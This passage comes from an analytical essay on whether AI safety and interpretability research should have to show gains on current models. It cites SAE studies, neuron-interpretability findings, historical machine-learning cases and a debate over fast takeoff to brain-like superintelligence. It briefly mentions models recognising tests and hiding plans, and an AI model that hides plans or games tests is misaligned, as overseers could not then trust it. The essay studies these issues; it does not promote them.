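Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), studied SAE probes in difficult conditions. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the probes did not consistently beat simpler methods, and that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. AxBench, a comparison by Wu and colleagues, tested steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to push its output toward a concept. Simple methods outperformed SAEs. That result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, cites a later paper arguing that SAEs can steer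 better than simple methods.

SAEs did help researchers find things they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues discovered through their SAE probes that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They fixed this before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws with simpler tools too. In another project, researchers used SAEs to find components that seem to track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. By altering these components, they could make the model invent facts or say it did not know the answer to an easy question. Nanda concluded that SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

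The team then moved most of its effort elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who also uses SAEs, thought the harmful-intent test did not justify that conclusion. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data, and that the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Nanda replied that the team had also based its decision on failures at other tasks and known defects in SAEs, and that the size of the gap still suggested that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

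Marks is right about the probes that use a few components. But the linear probe on *x̂* was not limited to a few components, and it also did worse. A perfect SAE would rebuild *x* exactly, so this result shows a defect in the SAEs. Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the components to decide which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and co-authors removed a gender bias from a classifier this way. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made that success less impressive.

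This is good evidence that researchers can misjudge their own progress, and that a well-chosen task can correct them. The evidence that such a task predicts later value is much weaker. Smith and colleagues assumed that a tool that will eventually be useful should already do something new. Marks similarly thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and partial version should be useful now. That is plausible for a tool that becomes steadily more useful as it improves, but it doesn't hold for one that becomes useful only when it is nearly complete, such as a method for showing that a model has no hidden plans.

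### The neuron findings of 2026

Some neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to things that seem unrelated. In the early image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers working on SAEs assumed that networks pack concepts into neurons arbitrarily, and they designed SAEs to separate those concepts again.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped spread this view, argued that researchers had misread the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* explains that Cammarata now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

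According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, the estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

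With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. Nanda told reporters that Cammarata's definition was too loose and that the work did not significantly change the big picture. Nanda also worries that people could understand each neuron and still miss what several do together. But Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), separately support the idea that researchers had underrated neurons. They found that neurons of a common type formed as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE components, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs when tracing the causes of a model's behaviour.

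Supporters of a performance gate can cite part of this. Neurons are the simplest alternative to SAEs, and an early, careful comparison between the two might have saved a great deal of work. But such a comparison tests an assumption and need not improve any model. Cammarata's evidence came from many months of studying neurons and concerns how many of them people can interpret. The task-based tests had shown that SAEs fell short without showing why. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such single concept.

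If Cammarata is right, the field built a large research programme on an assumption that needed more study. The mistake hurt even those who helped make it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts that Cammarata had earlier stopped exploring interpretability, feeling pessimistic about its progress. This favours close work on current models but counts against requiring it to produce a gain. Google DeepMind's rules would have allowed such a project as long as it led to a testable prediction, though a project lasting many months fits poorly with a two-week check.

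### Discoveries that nobody planned

The researcher Richard Ngo objected to Google DeepMind's announcement in a comment beneath it. He argued that people who plan around impact and work that yields benefits within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he wrote, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, made a similar case at a workshop that month. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) describes how Galileo won over the Venetian senate by using a telescope to spot distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader objected that Galileo hoped to learn something about the scientific debates of his time, so this was not idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the text.

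These examples are stronger against a demand for practical gains than against a demand for evidence. Nanda says that tests on objective tasks show whether an insight is true, and that researchers also need a link to a larger goal because a true insight may be useless. Newton, Darwin and Galileo could not have named the eventual uses of their work, but they had plenty of evidence that it was true. Galileo was sketching the Moon in 1609, the year he built his first telescope. All three would have met a requirement for evidence alone, but a performance gate would have stopped them because it requires a practical gain at the outset.

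Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then clarified that the strongest criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety, and that Shah's team took a more principled approach. They still disagree about whether incremental engineering can be relied on. Ngo thinks its success depends on luck without a scientific understanding of intelligence, while Shah expects it to do good on balance, even though any one project might backfire. Another commenter objected to Ngo's position on the grounds that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

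The team concedes that basic science may produce the biggest discoveries and that a strict time limit may sacrifice some of them. If so, the projects that fail the check could be worth far more than those that pass, and this is when such a check does the most harm. The team answers that research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, even if AGI is twenty years away. It also gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years, because current models would then be the best guide and there would be little time for anything else.

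A short deadline also makes it riskier to wait for better models. People had discussed test recognition for years before models clearly showed it, and simple tools then had some success against it. Waiting worked in that case, but it would not work for a failure that first appears in a system already capable of causing a catastrophe.

### Tests during research and tests after it

Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, agrees that researchers need a test, but finds objective tasks useful as a final check and not particularly helpful before that. One of Lindsey's projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, and eventually found that a model's characters seemed to differ internally mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. Only then could they ask a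 testable question, such as whether strengthening that pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind reports Lindsey's approach with approval and accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task.

Its reply is that Lindsey's team is unusual. The team studies new models before almost anyone else, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, and it has excellent judgement about what to pursue. Most researchers lack these advantages and need firmer limits. This is a reasonable basis for advising a new researcher, but it weakens the case for a uniform rule, because the right time limit then depends on who is doing the work and what they have access to. The reply also relies on trust in a researcher's judgement, which the argument for requiring results was meant to avoid.

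Other critics fear that researchers will pursue good test results in place of the understanding that the tests are meant to check. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behaviour. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they have to compete on the second scoreboard with people who ignore the internals. Yogesh predicts that the research that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh's example is a method from Anthropic that trains a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic warns that the descriptions may include things that are not there.

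Google DeepMind can answer that a proxy task may test understanding directly, as the hybrid reasoning model did, and that meets the objection in principle. Yogesh's worry is about what happens in practice. The essay has no data on this, but the worry is credible because benchmark scores became nearly required after 2012. A reviewer can also check a score much faster than an explanation. And understanding can lead to better models later, even if the research didn't aim to improve them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that interpretability researchers discovered and that later helped others design better models of a different type.

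Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that ambitious research can get feedback without producing practical gains. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to the Google DeepMind team, Gao proposes measuring understanding directly. Researchers first identify a circuit, the small part of a network that they think produces a behaviour. They then replace the activity of everything else with its average and check whether the behaviour survives. A well-known circuit from 2022 had over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen components with 64 channels each. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret.

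Researchers can fail this test, and passing it requires no gain on a model in use. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so those measures are hard to satisfy by accident. Work on SAEs gives a reason for caution, though. Reconstruction error was also an internal measure, and researchers learned little from the months in which it improved. Google DeepMind therefore wants evidence that does not depend only on interpretability's own concepts. A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that any person could fully understand a large model, but still wanted ambitious work in the mix because more of it might apply to very different future systems.

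The two sides are close on that last point. Google DeepMind agrees that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven science. It says its advice is for the next person deciding what to work on, and it thinks too many people already choose basic science because they enjoy it. It admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Even if it is, an argument about the next researcher can't justify a rule for all researchers. If every funder and reviewer required a gain, the curiosity-driven science that Google DeepMind wants some people to pursue would have no support.

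## The argument that major advances first show no gain

A rule that every funder and reviewer followed could also do damage that nobody would notice. Lotfi and colleagues make this argument about benchmark scores, which they regard as the dominant standard in machine learning. It has four steps:

1. Some ideas prove most valuable for a purpose that nobody had in mind when they were new.
2. They can serve that purpose only if people keep them alive until then, by developing them, teaching them or at least remembering them.
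3. When funders, reviewers and employers all judge by one criterion, researchers have little reason to keep working on ideas that do badly on it.
4. Nobody can observe the discoveries that the abandoned ideas would have led to.

If all four hold, a dominant criterion does hidden harm, even if it seems to work well. A performance gate is stricter than the habits Lotfi and colleagues describe, so it probably does more harm.

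They call this an exaptation tax. Gould and Vrba coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a biological trait that evolved for one function and later took on another. Some bones in the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. They had to survive in that role to be available for the new one, but their usefulness in the jaw doesn't explain why they matter for hearing.

The jaw bones survived because animals were using them, and some of the examples from computing are similar. Companies developed graphics cards for video games long before anyone trained large neural networks on them. The U-Net, a type of neural network, began in 2015 as a tool for outlining structures in medical images. By 2020 other researchers had made it the core of diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. Each was useful in one field from the start, before another field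 needed it, so a funder could have protected both by supporting several fields with different tasks. A performance gate would not have protected them, because it counts only gains on AI systems.

In most of the other cases, an idea eventually served its intended purpose, but only after years of neglect. These cases matter more for foundational safety research, because the researchers usually know what they want their work to be used for. Whether a requirement to show results would have stopped these ideas depends on how well they performed at the time.

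### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for training neural networks. It works back through the layers from the error in a network's output, calculating how much a small change in each of the network's numbers would change the error. Training then adjusts all the numbers to reduce the error.

The mathematics of backpropagation is older than its use in AI. According to Lotfi and colleagues, it first appeared in 1970 in Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis, which was written in Finnish about the build-up of rounding errors in calculations and did not mention neural networks. Related ideas had appeared in control theory in 1960. Paul Werbos applied the method to neural networks in a 1974 doctoral thesis, while trying to forecast political events. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized it in machine learning only in 1986.

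There was nothing to score backpropagation on until DARPA's speech contests began in 1987, so it didn't get bad scores in those sixteen years. The opinion of leading researchers held neural networks back. According to Koch and Peterson, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not solve certain easy problems, and dismissed most of the research on them as worthless. Networks with extra layers between input and output don't have this limitation, and backpropagation could train them, but no one at the time knew about both the method and the problem.

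Lotfi and colleagues conclude that AI researchers could not have used benchmarks to find backpropagation, because they could not have specified what they needed. That seems right, but a rule requiring performance gains could not have rejected Linnainmaa's thesis, because he was not asking for AI research funding. The case is better evidence for the value of contact between fields than for any particular rule for choosing projects within a field.

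### Neural networks and support vector machines

Around 2000, many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Lotfi and colleagues say that support vector machines appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time, which misled the field. The error rates that LeCun, Cortes and Burges list in *The MNIST Database* suggest that they did not appear stronger, at least for handwritten digits. The networks in this table are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detectors at every position in an image.

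| Year and training data | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, original images only | 1.4% | 0.95% |
| 1998, with distorted copies added | 0.8% | 0.8%, or 0.7% for several networks combined |
| 2002 (support vector machine) and 2003 (network), with altered copies added | 0.56% | 0.4% |

The test has 10,000 images, so the gap between 0.8% and 0.7% is only ten images. Support vector machines led this list for about a year. They were clearly ahead of simpler, non-convolutional neural networks, though, one of which got 4.7% of the digits wrong in 1998.

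Convolutional networks also had a practical use. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) reports that a commercial system based on them was reading several million bank cheques a day. Most of the field lost interest in them even though, in 1998, they would have met a requirement to show good performance.

Koch and Peterson offer other reasons for the change. Neural networks took a lot of trial and error to train, were slow on the computers of the day, and weren't guaranteed to reach the best solution. Support vector machines gave good results and had attractive statistical guarantees. Koch and Peterson also report that the main approaches of the period were all reasonably competitive in accuracy. So researchers who preferred support vector machines relied on convenience and theory at least as much as on accuracy.

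Earlier networks had lacked enough computing power and data. By 2012 graphics cards and ImageNet had supplied both, and AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in its 1989 predecessor. Even the simpler kind of network benefited. In 2010 a much larger one, trained on distorted images using a graphics card, got only 0.35% of the MNIST digits wrong.

The MNIST results are therefore poor evidence that good ideas start with bad scores, but they do show that a benchmark score may not reflect a method's potential. The two approaches had almost the same score in 1998, and fourteen years later one was far ahead. MNIST measured how well each method worked with the data and computers available at the time, and could not show which would gain more from better ones. Foundational safety research is hard to evaluate for the same reason, because its value depends on how it will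 work with systems that don't exist yet.

### Memory networks and machine translation

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes sequences, such as the words in a sentence, while retaining information from much earlier in the sequence. Lotfi and colleagues recount that it gathered citations slowly for about a decade while researchers focused on support vector machines. It later powered widely used voice assistants and sustained the line of research that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

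They present the LSTM case with the most feeling but give no scores for it. The slow growth in its citations shows that few researchers were interested in the LSTM, but it may still have performed well, since a method can be the best available for a problem that hardly anyone is working on.

Neural machine translation is a better example of an idea that could not compete at first. Researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but for many years afterwards statistical systems did better on the standard benchmarks. These systems chose translations using probabilities estimated from large collections of translated text, and their makers had spent years tuning them and building software around them. Anyone introducing a new approach also had to match all of that work. Neural systems caught up in 2014, when computing power, data and training methods had improved enough to make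 them competitive quickly.

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmark results eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, but argue that the pressure to compete can delay such a change. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to that pressure. If neural translation needed computers that did not exist in 2000, more funding then might have achieved little beyond training people who could move faster once the computers arrived.

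Neural translation research had an unexpected later use. In 2014, researchers working on it developed attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant words in a sentence. Attention became the basis of the transformer in 2017. Google DeepMind then adapted this kind of design to predict the shapes of proteins, in work that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lotfi and colleagues write that solving a great problem in biology required first having linguists in AI. But translation researchers had their own benchmarks throughout, so this is evidence for supporting work on a range of tasks, not for doing without benchmarks.

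### Generative adversarial networks

The best-documented case is a method for generating images that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It trains two networks against each other. A generator, *G*, turns random numbers, *z*, into an image, and a discriminator, *D*, estimates the probability that an image, *x*, is real. The discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity, and the generator tries to minimise it:

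E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Here E stands for an average, taken over real images in the left term and over random inputs in the right term. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks could represent any function, the generator would do best by reproducing the distribution of real images exactly. The discriminator could then only guess, so *D* would be ½ everywhere and the quantity would equal 2 log ½, or −log 4.

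Lotfi and colleagues point out that the paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and that one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. The paper later became one of the most cited in machine learning. They think the value of its general framework was hard to measure by existing standards.

The paper did have good scores, though. It compared the new method with three others on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, using an estimate of how probable each model made the test images, with higher scores being better.

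| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial networks | 225 | 2057 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 |
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 |

The new method came first on digits and second on faces, where the gap to the leader was within the margin of error. The NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Generative Adversarial Nets* are also more favourable than the one quotation suggests. One reviewer recommended acceptance but found the work preliminary, with primitive theory and basic experiments. Another called the scores competitive and wanted results on real tasks or real data. The sceptical reviewer found the idea appealing but doubted that the experiments showed a significant improvement, and encouraged the authors to try again at a later conference. The authors replied that other recent papers at the main conferences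 had used equally simple data, and NIPS accepted the paper.

NIPS would probably have rejected the paper if it had insisted on a gain in a real application. An interesting idea with good results on small problems was enough for the reviewers. This favours a lenient standard over a strict one, but because the paper had those results, it isn't an example of an advance with no gain to show.

The scores turned out to be nearly worthless. To get them, researchers generated a large set of images from a model, placed a small blur around each one in the space of possible images, and calculated how probable this made the real test images. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the method worked poorly for complex data, but they knew of nothing better. A year later, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) tested it in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Real digits scored 243, while a crude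 model that groups similar digits together scored 313, so the method rated the model's output above real digits. An early diffusion model scored 220, slightly below the adversarial networks, although models of this type later produced images of very high quality.

Theis and colleagues also showed that more respectable measures can disagree completely. Suppose *p* is an excellent model of images and *q* produces only noise. Build a new model that uses *p* 1% of the time and *q* the other 99%. The log-probability it gives to a real image is

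log[0.01*p*(*x*) + 0.99*q*(*x*)] ≥ log *p*(*x*) − log 100.

The new model keeps almost all of the excellent model's score even though 99% of its pictures are noise, because log 100 is only about 4.6 and the scores of different models of even small colour images can differ by thousands. Conversely, a program that stores and reproduces its training images makes convincing pictures but scores poorly on any image it hasn't stored.

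Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers should test a model directly on its intended use. That was possible for image generation, but it isn't for research on AI systems that don't exist yet. Even in image generation, where anyone could look at the pictures, a funder who relied on a single evaluation measure could have chosen the wrong methods.

### Delayed recognition and small teams

In 2004 Anthony van Raan wrote about "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then become influential. Lotfi and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers may recognise a piece of work only when complementary tools or applications arrive. Sleeping beauties show that recognition can be delayed, but studies of them track citations rather than performance, so they don't show how many important papers lacked a measurable gain when they were new. Without that number, we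 can't estimate how much valuable work a requirement to show results on current systems would reject.

Lotfi and colleagues also draw on a 2019 study of 65 million papers and patents by Wu, Wang and Evans, which found that small teams more often disrupted existing lines of work, while large teams more often developed them. Uzzi and colleagues found in 2013 that the most influential papers tend to combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. Lotfi and colleagues infer that benchmarks make such work less common by favouring teams with large computers and many engineers.

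This inference needs a further step, because a small team can still get a good score. AlexNet, whose paper had three authors, changed the field by winning a benchmark competition. The inference is more plausible today than in 2012, since competitive results now often require far more computing power than a small team can afford. Requiring gains on the largest current models would make this worse, while accepting gains on small models would do less harm.

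*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) complicates this argument. It followed the careers, over 20 years, of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet appeared in 2012. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less citation impact after 2012. Scientists who had already been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to change direction.

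So people who stick to an unfashionable approach may be slow to adapt. But citations reflect what the field currently values. A statistical method that will become important again in 2035 would look the same in these data as one that never will, which is the problem Lotfi and colleagues describe.

Bao and colleagues also review research on how institutions treat new ideas. Several studies found that grant panels mark down novel proposals and prefer extensions of established work, partly because few reviewers are qualified to judge really new work. By contrast, there is some evidence that journal reviewers and editors favour novel papers. A funder who drops the performance gate and relies on a panel of experts may therefore reject many of the same unusual ideas for a different reason.

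### The ideas that failed

The argument's most serious weakness is that Lotfi and colleagues chose their cases because the ideas had succeeded. Many other ideas also showed no gain at first and never produced one. Leaving out those failures can make early results seem less informative than they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new ideas show an early gain and 900 do not, and that 6 of the 100 and 9 of the 900 become major advances. A historian who studied only the 15 successes would find that 60% of them began without a gain, and might conclude that early results are a poor guide to which ideas will succeed. Yet an idea with an early gain would be six times as likely to succeed, at 6% compared with 1%.

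Nobody has counted the failures, but the early research that DARPA funded with few conditions gives some idea of them. Methods that solved small problems rarely worked on harder ones. The language researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "fallacy of the first step" for the belief that they would. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, quoted a comparison of this belief to thinking that the first primate to climb a tree had begun a journey to the Moon.

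This period wasn't a fair trial of open-ended research either. Edward Feigenbaum, who received some of these grants, recalled that outsiders thought the money went to an inner circle of a few leaders and their students. Neural networks were out of favour for much of this time, even though no benchmark ruled them out. A field can concentrate on a few approaches because its leaders prefer them, and without benchmarks, outsiders don't even have a score they could use to prove those leaders wrong.

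### Benchmarks as a help to neglected ideas

Several of the neglected ideas needed a benchmark to win acceptance. The statistical approach that won DARPA's speech contests had existed since the 1960s. According to John Makhoul, who helped build the winning program, linguists who favoured theory had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Neural networks also gained acceptance through a benchmark, in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without benchmarks the field might still not have accepted them.

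Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up the freedom that people usually consider essential to basic science. With tasks and scores set from outside, researchers no longer had to agree about the nature of intelligence. On this view, demand for commercial products such as automated customer service, rather than a theory of the mind, brought AI closer to its original goal.

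In reply, Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks were essential for choosing between approaches, but say that there also had to be approaches to choose from. Researchers kept working on neural networks, for example, through two periods when most AI funding disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues argue that selection by benchmark has drawn on existing approaches more than it has produced new ones. They add that its success at making AI more capable doesn't show that it will make AI safe, since nobody has validated the safety scores in the same way.

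The point about harvesting is sound to the extent that a competition can't reward a method nobody has developed. But Koch and Peterson's history also shows that competition can encourage exploration, at least for a time. In the 1990s and early 2000s, when benchmarks were already common, researchers developed a wide range of methods, including support vector machines, decision trees and several kinds of probabilistic model. Variety declined only when one approach began to win nearly everywhere.

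### Why the neglected ideas survived

A critic can also point out that every idea in these case histories survived. If benchmarks were as destructive as Lotfi and colleagues fear, some would probably have disappeared.

The ideas may have survived because benchmarks were not yet so dominant. According to Koch and Peterson, accuracy was the most important standard in the 1990s, but not the only one. The first editor of the field's first journal asked for papers with theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Researchers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which made it possible to recognize methods that learned from little data. Two of the main mathematical theories of learning also included simplicity or efficiency as criteria, so a neural network researcher who fell behind on one standard could still have something to publish.

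This weakens the objection, because an idea's survival under several standards is weak evidence that it would have survived under one. It also weakens the original argument. Lotfi and colleagues can't point to an idea that a strict gate destroyed, since machine learning didn't have a strict gate in the years their main examples come from. The field has been closer to having one since 2012, and research on rival methods has stagnated in that period. Klinger and colleagues analysed 110,000 AI papers and found that the variety of topics had stopped increasing. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only one possible cause, along with the cost of computing, the influence of industry, and researchers' preference for what works.

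Others may object that ideas with no early gains can now be developed at the leading companies, which have the resources to ignore benchmarks and explore. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a few organisations would then decide which questions anyone studies. They also suspect that competing companies will do too little work on safety, since much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

### The comparison with endangered species

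The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can disprove a harm that nobody can observe. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't say what the field would have discovered under different rules. They compare this to conservation, where nobody can say which extinct species would have proved essential, but most people still accept that a variety of species is worth protecting. They argue that when nobody knows which research directions will matter, losing variety does harm on average, even if no particular loss is visible.

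The comparison is helpful, but neglected ideas are easier to recover than extinct species, because a theorem stays in the library and several people can discover the same method independently. Backpropagation didn't need continuous support between 1970 and 1986. A field can lose people with the relevant skills more permanently, since a new generation may need years to relearn what the last one knew. For most ideas, then, the likely harm from requiring results on current systems is delay rather than permanent loss. Conservationists also have limited budgets and have to choose what to protect. Accepting that variety has value doesn't settle how much of it a funder should support, or how much to pay for it.

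Even so, the argument shows that reviewers should not reject a project solely because it fails a performance gate today. The project may show no gain because the data, hardware or training methods it needs are missing, rather than because the idea is wrong. Neural translation is the clearest example. The risk of rejecting a good idea is greater when the whole field applies the same rule. If one funder had turned down neural networks in 2000, another might have supported them, but under a shared rule every funder would have turned them down.

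The weight this argument deserves in AI safety depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. In the case histories, ideas often took many years to succeed: 16 for backpropagation, 17 for neural translation, and 23 for the network design behind AlexNet. If transformative AI is decades away, the field has time to wait for such ideas and good reason to keep pursuing them. If it is five years away, most ideas that need this long will come too late, whether or not anyone funds them. But a short deadline also makes delay more harmful. A nearly ready idea that needs only a more capable model would be of little use if the people who understood it had left the field before that model appeared.

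## Whether current systems share their foundations with future ones

A performance gate depends on transfer, meaning that a finding or method from current systems still holds for later, different ones. Later systems need to share only what the result relies on. A probe for harmful requests, for example, needs internal activity that researchers can record, whereas Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons assume only that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, however it was built.

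For the invented funder with 100 proposals and money for 25, the value of the gate depends on whether later systems resemble current ones. If they do, the funder supports 7 of the 10 projects that matter by using the gate, compared with an average of 2.5 by choosing at random. If later systems are so different that 10 other projects matter, none of which can show a gain today, the funder supports none of them by using the gate and still averages 2.5 by choosing at random. If *p* is the chance of resemblance, the gate yields 7*p* important projects on average, which is better than random choice when *p* is above about 36%. A funder can therefore be quite unsure about transfer and still do better on average with the gate, but it risks supporting none of the projects that matter.

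### The case for a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that the most dangerous AI will not be a language model. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that resembles the brain's. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop continuously into superintelligence.

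His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a single, roughly uniform learning system that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The whole brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same design made farming, science and rockets possible, though none of these played a part in survival on the savannah.

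Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories to explain its layers. They have turned some of these into simulations, but only as toy models with no practical use. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let researchers build a simulation that could learn to do everything the cortex does. The poor results so far therefore show only that nobody has found the right theory.

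He also thinks most of the work on the new approach will come before it looks relevant. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, which gives them a lot of existing knowledge at once but, in his view, keeps them from going far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares this to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond that level took little more. A new approach will also attract little money or attention until it can do something language models can't.

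Once the new approach looks impressive, Byrnes guesses that getting it to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the comparable figure for language models in the millions. Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover all of it. He expects it to be short because he can't think of an obstacle that would hold a system up for long between doing impressive work and reaching superintelligence. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 papers about the brain.

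Progress in language models has looked much slower than this, with many small improvements to their algorithms adding up over years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this picture is somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he thinks it reflects language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AI would not share.

Safety researchers therefore have to prepare while the new approach is obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. Byrnes doesn't discuss funding rules, but his argument is a serious problem for a performance gate. He expects superintelligence in about 5 to 25 years. Researchers could show that work on brain-like AI improves a system in use only during the last two of those years, at most, and by then there might be no time left to do the work.

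### The case for gradual progress

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave detailed reasons to expect slower progress. Greenblatt expects weaker versions of any new approach to come first and to run on very large computers. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might eventually be enough to train AI as capable as a person. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before that becomes possible, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, so its benefits would show up as improvements in systems already in use.

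Greenblatt also denies that a simple idea has to lead to fast progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to develop. Board games don't clearly support Byrnes either, because programs took years to pass through the range of human ability in both chess and Go. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill at Go for each tenfold increase in computing. Improving from a skilled player's level (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI at the level of top humans, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing (10^(5.5/1.2)).

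Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm is probably made of many parts that were each worth having, and AI researchers who copied some of them should get some of the benefit. A third commenter replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. Byrnes accepted that early versions would work less well, but said they wouldn't do anything that language models couldn't.

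That reply is convincing when applied to a performance gate. A part of the brain only had to help a fish survive, whereas a new learning algorithm has to compete with systems that cost billions of dollars. So even if researchers can measure gradual progress, the new approach may show no gain over existing AI for most of its development. It would pass the gate early only if developers found a way to add it to language models, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because he thinks that the cortex's learning algorithm is what matters and that language model developers already know about the brain's other tricks.

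Greenblatt is less dismissive of a sudden jump to superintelligence than the tone of the debate suggests. Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 advanced chips, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. That is the extreme case, and Byrnes allows up to two years. For a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, Greenblatt's estimate is 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any time before superintelligence. Greenblatt adds that people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility. A 10–20% chance is high enough to justify some work that would be rejected if research had to show results on current systems, though not high enough to justify reorganising the field.

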